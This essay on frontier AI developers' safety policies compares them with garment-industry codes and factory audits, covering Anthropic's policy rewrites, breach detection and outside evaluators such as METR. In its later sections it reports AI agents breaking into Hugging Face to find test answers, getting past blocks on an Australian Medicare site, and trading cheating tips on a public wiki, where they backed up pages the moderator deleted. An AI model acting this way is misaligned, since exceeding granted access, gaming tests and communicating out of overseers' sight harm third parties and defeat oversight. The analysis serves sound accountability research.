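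Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if every developer goes ahead and 2 per cent if they all pause. If only the most careful developer pauses, a careless rival takes the lead and the chance is 12 per cent, which is higher than if nobody had paused.

This argument depends on the 12 being larger than the 10. Someone who thinks that a lone pause would slow the race, or shock a government into acting, might replace the 12 with an 8, which would make the old pledge look wise. Nobody has measured this figure. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

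Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, has defended it at length in a personal capacity. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had bound itself, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard the policy would be to change. He thinks the old policy worked well when it set a difficult but attainable goal, such as making it hard to trick models into helping with biological weapons, but badly when it set goals no company could reach in time, such as security against the most capable states.

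Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would be a useful warning. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped work during such a period would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

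Karnofsky's other main argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to pause, so the company had a strong incentive not to make that finding. He says he felt this pressure but does not think it led to unreasonable decisions.

Later events give this argument some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its automated research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The company's shares were due to begin trading nine days later. If the finding had triggered a compulsory pause, Anthropic would have had a very strong reason to delay making it.

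The finding may still have come late. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's position as of mid-July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with the penalty removed, the company seems to have had some difficulty judging itself.

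Karnofsky also predicted that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Less than six months later, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra under its Preparedness Framework. That delay followed an embarrassing intrusion and may not count as significant in his sense, but it suggests that written rules can slow a company down more than he expected.

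### What a revisable promise is worth

A promise is most useful when the person who made it would rather do something else, so a pledge from Anthropic to delay a model matters only when the company wants to release it. Critics argue that if Anthropic can withdraw the pledge once keeping it would hurt its business, the public cannot rely on it in those cases.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to AI policy, lists the rewrite among actions he thinks fit poorly with the company's talk of caution. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin objected to version 3 because it abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with his own list, including the company's support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. These are reasons to trust Anthropic's judgement, but they do little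 to answer Calvin's complaint, because a written commitment is supposed to work even when outsiders do not trust the company's judgement.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have honoured the pledge and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the exit, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow.

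They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a very capable model. Such promises would hardly slow the company down, so the collective action argument doesn't justify leaving them out.

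The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

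OpenAI's clause resembles the exit in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, since both start with a strict rule and allow an exception. Version 3.0 starts from a lower level, as Williams and Freund observe, and rises only if other companies do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause has the advantage of producing a public statement whenever the company uses it. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold and can also rewrite the clause. Its April 2025 framework replaced one from December 2023.

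### Learning or escaping

Some revision is sensible, because the people who wrote the first policies had to guess at tests and safeguards for models that did not yet exist. A board may revise a rule because evidence shows it was a poor way to reduce risk, or to escape the burden of obeying it. It may have both motives at once, and outsiders cannot know its motives directly, but they can look at how it makes the change.

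Timing is the most obvious clue, because a change made shortly before a rule would have applied deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic brought that standard into force later the same month. The company explained that the dangers in question did not call for protection against sophisticated insiders. This may be right, but it reached that conclusion just when the stricter standard would have begun to burden it.

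In an earlier case, Anthropic changed a rule after breaking it. Its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A brand that caught a factory exceeding the limit on working hours and responded by doubling the limit would face ridicule. The comparison is a little unfair, since shorter hours are valuable in themselves, while the testing interval is only a means to good testing. Anthropic also reported its own missed deadline, when it could have changed the rule without mentioning the breach.

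The research threshold is harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

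The rewrite looks like an escape, but Karnofsky had been pressing for it since February 2025, and Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 then clarified the remaining threshold. Anthropic gave coherent reasons for both changes, but each ruled out a reading under which it would have reached the threshold sooner. Version 3.1 specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, and version 3.4 that a dramatic boost from AI would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing.

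Published comparisons, or redlines, help readers spot such patterns. By May 2026 Anthropic had posted them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table of every promise dropped, kept or added would have been more useful. Anthropic records changes to its Roadmap more thoroughly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and deadline of each former goal, so readers can see whether a deadline has slipped. One goal, on finding ways around the company's own safeguards, was due in January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it finished in October 2026.

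Advance notice would help more, because it gives critics and employees time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and it published version 3.0 on the day itself. Requiring ninety days' notice would make it much harder for a company to escape a commitment at the last minute, as would applying a looser version only to models whose training has not yet begun. SB 53 has provisions on changed frameworks, but Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties.

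Finally, it matters who approves the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose revisions and also decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. The trust can object, but the board does not need its consent. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, and it could give the trust the same power over changes to the policy.

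## What outsiders can see of a breach

A company has little reason to rewrite an awkward rule if nobody would notice it breaking that rule. The chance of discovery, *q*, in the condition *c* < *qL* was an invented number. The real chance depends on what kind of promise the company has broken and who could notice.

### Why factory abuse gets out

Outsiders can learn of a breach at a garment factory from its hundreds of workers, who know how long a shift lasted and whether the fire exit was locked. A reporter or union organiser can meet them at the gate or at home without asking the brand or the factory's manager for permission. Some workers also take home evidence such as pay slips, which anyone who knows the local minimum wage can check. In 1992 the labour activist Jeff Ballinger published an Indonesian shoe worker's pay slip in *Harper's Magazine*, and readers could compare her wages with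 the price of the Nike shoes she made.

Outsiders first have to know which factories supply which brands, though. Nike did not publish a full list of its contract factories until 2005, so before then a campaigner who found abuse in a factory might also have had to prove that it worked for Nike. Hidden subcontractors don't appear on any list. Even a disaster may not reveal who the buyers were. After the Rana Plaza collapse, activists searched the rubble for clothing labels to find out which companies had placed orders with the factories inside.

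Some violations are harder to see than others. A visitor can photograph a blocked exit but not a manager's quiet threat to sack anyone who joins a union, and a second set of books can hide unpaid overtime. Factories have hardly been transparent, and Kuruvilla and colleagues blamed opacity for part of the codes' poor record. But a brand that wanted to keep abuse secret had to rely on the silence of many people it did not employ.

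### What stays inside an AI developer

Anyone can read an AI developer's safety policy and system cards. Anyone can also use a released model, run public benchmarks on it and try to talk it into answering forbidden questions, so a weak filter on a public product is fairly easy to find. Most of the work that the policies promise happens out of sight:

- A system card contains test scores and a few examples, while the developer keeps the full logs.
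- Outsiders can probe the filters on a public model, but they cannot inspect the company's internal monitoring or its defences against thieves.
- Developers do not normally announce a training run when it starts, or report everything that went wrong during it. Anthropic's faulty training environments of April 2026 are known only because the company described them.
- Internal deployment can involve models that the public has never heard of, and a model that the developer never releases may never get a system card.

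A developer keeps far better records than a factory, as Anthropic's search of its old test runs showed. But the people who can read those records work for the developer, and the records might embarrass it.

Vague promises make a breach even harder to prove. If a developer has written only that it "may consider" a pause, an outsider could not prove a breach even with a complete set of logs. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording in most policies.

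### Three kinds of breach

Outsiders' chances of finding a failure depend on where it leaves evidence. In a disclosure breach, the evidence is in the developer's own publications, which contradict each other. In a process breach, the developer skips or weakens a promised test, safeguard or review, and the evidence stays inside the company. An outcome failure is an event outside the company that the policy was meant to prevent. For example, if a model breaks into someone else's computers, it may leave evidence there.

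| Kind | Equivalent in clothing | Who can detect it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure breach | A brand promises yearly inspections and reports fewer | Anyone who reads the documents closely |
| Process breach | A brand pays for an inspection that never took place | The developer's staff, and outsiders only if the company, an employee or an auditor with access tells them |
| Outcome failure | A fire in a factory, or a child at work in a hidden workshop | The victim, outside researchers or the developer, though tracing the event to its source may require the developer's records |

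An outcome failure does not prove that the developer broke its policy. A company could run every promised test and still miss a danger, just as a factory could pass an honest fire inspection and later burn down. A process breach may also harm nobody. After an intrusion, outsiders often have reason to ask whether the promised safeguards were in place, but that is a question about a process they cannot see.

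### A case built from public documents

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Within a week a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. Such a breach would also have violated Californian law, because SB 53 had come into force in January.

The group compared the framework with the model's system card. The framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI said in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to Model Republic, which presents the Midas Project's findings, OpenAI acknowledged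 on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI denied any breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card clarified it. OpenAI argued that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. The company said that its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that its internal experts agreed, but it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

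The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Three outside commentators, Nathan Calvin, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, read the documents and did not find the rule ambiguous.

The critics have the better argument about timing. If a company explains what a rule means in the same document that announces the model, readers cannot tell whether the interpretation guided the decision or was found afterwards to justify it. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy. They spotted the apparent breach quickly, but California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating, and Model Republic points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute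 before a model's release.

Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case without the admission on page 29 of OpenAI's system card, and a more cynical developer might conclude that it should disclose less in its system cards.

Outsiders can catch a company breaking a precise promise more easily than a vague one, such as a promise of "acceptable" honesty. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Model Republic reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

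Public documents were less useful in a case at Google, where outsiders could see a jump in a test score but could not check which model had produced it. The company had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

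### Shortfalls that only Anthropic could report

In October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short. The best known is that it finished a round of tests three days late. It had also changed its test of autonomy without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned for a sixfold increase in scale.

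The remaining shortfall was potentially the most serious. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50. It scores 35 when it must answer at once and 55 when it can reason first. A developer that runs only the first test would report 35, and readers would think the model is safe. Anthropic had recorded the omission in an internal report and considered the risk of a large underestimate low. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

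That may well be right, but nobody outside Anthropic could have compiled the list or can check that it is complete. Anthropic could have reported the same four mild shortfalls whether it had followed its policy closely or kept quiet about worse ones. There is no particular reason to suspect that it hid anything, and it deserves some credit for publishing at all.

Self-reporting also makes developers hard to compare, because a count of admitted process breaches mostly measures how willing each company is to admit them. If a rival had finished its tests three months late and said nothing, it would have looked more reliable than Anthropic.

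### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with its own AI tools. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the intruder had used, or even whether the model was a commercial one or one that anybody can download.

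OpenAI did not know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own models. On 19 July it began investigating suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

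OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed on 21 July that its models, while taking a test of hacking ability, had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

Hugging Face could see the damage, but identifying the source required OpenAI's records. Investigators might or might not have eventually traced the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The activists at Rana Plaza had a similar problem, although they could look for clothing labels.

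The intrusion led OpenAI to disclose facts about its internal processes that no outsider could have known. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, were leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. When Nike does not know about a workshop, the people who do know work for another firm, whereas at OpenAI they worked on another team in the same company.

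It is less clear whether OpenAI also broke its written policy. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which are meant to guard against a model working against its developers' intentions. Critics had raised concerns about the same safeguards five months earlier, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The question had become more urgent after a serious intrusion, but outsiders still had no means to answer it. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which left out the warnings in May.

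### Eighty-four days

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but the Australian government learned of its breach only through an email. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of a test. It got past repeated blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

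Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to describe what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The total delay was 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency.

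The Australian side was also slow. OpenAI's email sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours in a public inbox for security tips, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

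Some checking was reasonable, since a search through billions of runs presumably produces many false alarms. Still, four weeks is a long time to leave a government agency with a security hole that an AI agent has already found. OpenAI spoke to Hugging Face far sooner, but Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion and was looking for the culprit, whereas Services Australia was not looking for anyone.

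On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports. The Medicare incident does not appear to have been among them. Tom's Hardware explains that, for security reasons, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track". Delaying the public announcement makes sense, because publishing a weakness before it is repaired would help other attackers. But that reason does not justify a delay in telling the victim, who has to make the repair.

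The delay also kept relevant information from people making other decisions. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had then known about the Medicare incident for at least 20 days, and it told Services Australia nine days later. The agent was a different, internal model, so the incident is little direct evidence about Astra. But customers and officials deciding whether to trust OpenAI's control over its models would probably have wanted to know about it.

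Much of this timeline is public only because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and the government released almost 100 pages. If the agent had entered a private company's system, the company could have withheld its emails.

### Incidents that researchers found

Sometimes a third party, rather than the victim or the developer, brings an incident to light. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents had been using it since May to exchange messages, including tips on cheating at their tasks. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the original Reuters report, explains how the researchers linked the agents to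 OpenAI. About half the agents had signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* reports that the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and that the agents responded by making backups. So someone outside OpenAI was dealing with the problem for more than two months before the public learned of it. A volunteer clearing up thousands of odd edits has little reason to suspect a leading AI company and would probably take them for spam.

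Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Before publication, OpenAI said it could not respond to findings it had not had a chance to review. It denied a separate claim that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and said the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Within a week, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that researchers had found OpenAI's agents on at least 12 more websites.

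These discoveries were partly luck, because the agents wrote on public pages and many signed with their maker's name. Researchers could not have searched a private network the same way, and they would have had much more trouble identifying agents that left no names. By November, Reuters was reporting a wider pattern of OpenAI and other AI firms disclosing incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. When California sued OpenAI that month, Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

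### How far "rarely visible" still holds

Outsiders can see more than the phrase "rarely visible" suggests. A small watchdog group found apparent disclosure breaches at several leading developers by reading what they had published. Outcome failures also came to light repeatedly in 2026. That would have been hard to predict when the policies dealt mainly with catastrophes that had never happened. Agents that act on the internet leave traces on other people's machines, where the owners can find them.

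But the owners often miss the traces. Services Australia had not noticed its intruder, nor had the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its models broke into outside systems during tests. In those cases the public relied on a developer to search its own logs and report what it found. Nobody knows how many intrusions have gone unnoticed, so the known cases cannot give a reliable value for *q*.

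The original claim holds almost unchanged for process breaches. If a developer skips a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the omission doesn't leave strange edits on a website or trigger an alert to a security team. Outsiders may learn about it years later, from an accident or a former employee, or never.

Outsiders are therefore likely to discover a breach when published documents contradict each other, may discover one when a model breaks into someone else's system, and are unlikely to discover one when a company skips an internal test. A developer that cared only about its reputation would focus on keeping its documents consistent and neglect testing. Factory managers faced a similar choice when brands began to grade them, and many concentrated on getting a good grade.

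## What an auditor can check

Usually, only someone with permission to look inside an AI developer can find out that it skipped a safety test. Clothing brands have relied on private factory inspections for decades, and these show that auditors can miss a lot even when they are allowed inside.

### Two days in a factory

A factory often pays for its own social audit. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 auditors and 23 people at clothing suppliers and brands, cites a study of one large supplier to 70 brands. In nearly half the cases, the brand made the factory pay the auditor. An audit cost between $645 and $3,700, so auditors don't stay long.

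The factory may know the exact date of the visit, know only a window in which it will happen, or have no advance notice. The auditors have little time for the tour, the records and the interviews. A former representative of a European brand said that auditors have a day or two to cover everything from the environment to wages and working hours, and that they probably see only what the managers bring them.

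The interviews often take place in the factory, where managers can see who is talking. In a 2020 survey of 250 brands, only 10 per cent reported that their audits included interviews elsewhere. Hla Tun, a freelance auditor in Thailand and Myanmar, described asking workers who denied doing any overtime whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday.

The auditor's draft goes to a supervisor before it goes to the client. Than T., who led an audit in Myanmar for a Japanese brand, submitted more than 20 findings and got the report back with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor, Bima B., failed a factory that was hiding its working hours and paying less than the minimum wage, and later learned that the brand had hired a different auditing firm. Both accounts are recollections given under pseudonyms, but larger studies are consistent with them. An analysis of 16,795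 audits found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

The audit report goes to whoever paid for it. Auditing firms and brands do not normally publish these reports, so a worker cannot check what the auditor wrote about her factory.

Auditors can do much better when they have more time. One described an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included off-site interviews, and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Brands rarely pay for this kind of work unless there is a front-page scandal or the United States is threatening an import ban.

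### How factories pass

Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, interviews workers away from their factories and without their employers' knowledge. Its report *Hidden Harm* (2021) covers nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, and at most of them workers described at least one method of deceiving auditors. Managers coached workers to lie, and hid adolescent workers or told them to stay away on audit days. In Malaysia, recruiters gave workers inaccurate receipts to conceal forbidden fees, so some factories, like the auditors, may not have known about the fees. Some workers went along because they feared that if the factory failed the audit, it would lose its orders and they would lose their jobs.

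The interviews are better evidence of how deception works than of how common it is. Investigators did not ask every worker about audits, some workers had seen no deception, and three Indian manufacturing groups and two factories elsewhere denied the findings.

In a 2020 study of the wider industry, cited by Transparentem, Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and found that 45 per cent rested on "unreliable" or "falsified" information. This figure covers both forged payrolls and records that might only be unreliable, such as a payroll with gaps, so it is not the share of audits in which factories cheated. It also excludes deception that nobody noticed, so the share of audits with bad information could be higher.

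Two other estimates are similar in size but measure different things. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40 per cent had met workers who seemed to have rehearsed their answers. The Fair Labor Association found fake wage records at 40 per cent of the suppliers it audited in 2010.

Audits miss some abuse even when nobody forges records. Human Rights Watch reports that when the auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers in India, 28 per cent said they had experienced sexual harassment, while only 0.8 per cent of audits detected inhumane treatment of any kind. The first figure counts workers and the second counts audits, which makes the audits look even worse, because a single victim should be enough to produce a finding.

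### A hazard outside the audit

An honest auditor with plenty of time can still miss a danger that the checklist leaves out. Human Rights Watch notes that auditors had inspected factories in Rana Plaza before the building collapsed. The usual social audit covers things like workers' ages, pay, hours and fire safety. A factory could pass every item in a building that was about to collapse, because an inspector can check them all correctly without calculating whether the columns will hold up the floors above, which is a structural engineer's job.

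Reviews of AI models have similar limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. METR states in its summary that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment, roughly whether the model acts as its developers intend. A customer who hears only that an independent organisation evaluated the model may still assume that METR checked much more.

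### What carries over to AI

Researchers had compared AI audits with older kinds before developers began publishing safety policies. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and supply chains, and asked what made them effective. They focused mainly on harms such as biased hiring software rather than catastrophes, but most of the weaknesses they describe apply to audits for either.

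Payment is the best documented of these. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool instead of from the firms they inspected. Selling other services creates a similar problem. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and its fear of losing such a lucrative client probably contributed to Enron's accounting scandal. Some social auditors charge little for the audit and make their money advising the factory on how to fix the problems they found.

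METR avoids part of the problem. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. But a developer can stop granting access as easily as a brand can change auditors, and losing access would seriously harm an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that supply-chain auditors are more lenient at sites they have inspected before, though returning auditors also understand the business better, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results.

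A company can weaken an audit before it starts by limiting what the auditor can see. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that examined the documents for one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also controlled how the results reached the public. Companies often defend such limits by citing trade secrets, but every established audit system in the survey gives auditors some access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues consider poor access the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

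Vague wording, such as a promise of "acceptable" risk, hinders an auditor as much as it does an outside critic. The paper recommends replacing a question like "Is there bias?" with one about a particular provision of housing law.

Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, sets the scope and decides what the auditor may see. Many social audits work this way, and AI audits easily could too.

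### Judging an argument

A factory auditor checks present conditions against a list. For example, the auditor can see whether an exit is locked, and a second auditor who arrives the same afternoon should reach the same answer. An AI reviewer often has to judge an argument that a model, with its safeguards, is unlikely to cause a kind of disaster that has never happened.

For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, whose section on automated research relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion in that section. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A factory auditor who distrusts a timesheet can look for a better one,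 but METR objected mainly to the reasoning. Anthropic could be right about the risk even if its argument was poor.

Much of the evidence in these reviews comes from the developer. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report depended substantially on material that Anthropic had not published, including the survey and internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company. For an earlier review, of a 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff, all supplied by Anthropic.

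Even good tests may not predict how an AI model will behave in ordinary use, partly because the model may behave differently during a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside a test's specific settings.

An AI reviewer has one advantage over a garment factory auditor, who cannot rerun a past shift. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let the reviewer repeat a test on it.

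Some AI reviews could also work much like factory inspections. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could check whether a Risk Report came out on time and reached the people meant to see it. This is probably the most direct way for an outsider to find a breach of procedure, though the review won't cover outcomes.

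### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare the omissions significant. The trust can also request a review when these conditions are not met.

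Anthropic's reviewers work under better terms than most social auditors. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI developers. They receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct and its redactions.

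METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much an outsider can learn with generous access, though little of it may reach the public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, some employees had estimated that they were working up to twelve times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

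METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot." He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

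That may well be true, but the public still has to take METR's word for how it reached its conclusions. Taking METR's word is better than taking Anthropic's, and far better than relying on a social audit whose report nobody outside the business can read. But other researchers cannot check whether METR made a mistake, and METR admits to considerable uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence.

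The assessment bore directly on Anthropic's policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the assessment, wrote that the company seemed already to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its stock market filing of 10 November. METR's work may have made that finding harder to avoid, although Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis.

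### Evaluators at the next desk

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through its development instead of testing it for a few days before release. METR's access to Opus 5.5 had lasted ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

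The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Enron case supports their argument, since Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services.

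METR's arrangement looks considerably stronger. Six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists exceptions to this access, including customer data, communications with lawyers and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions went too far.

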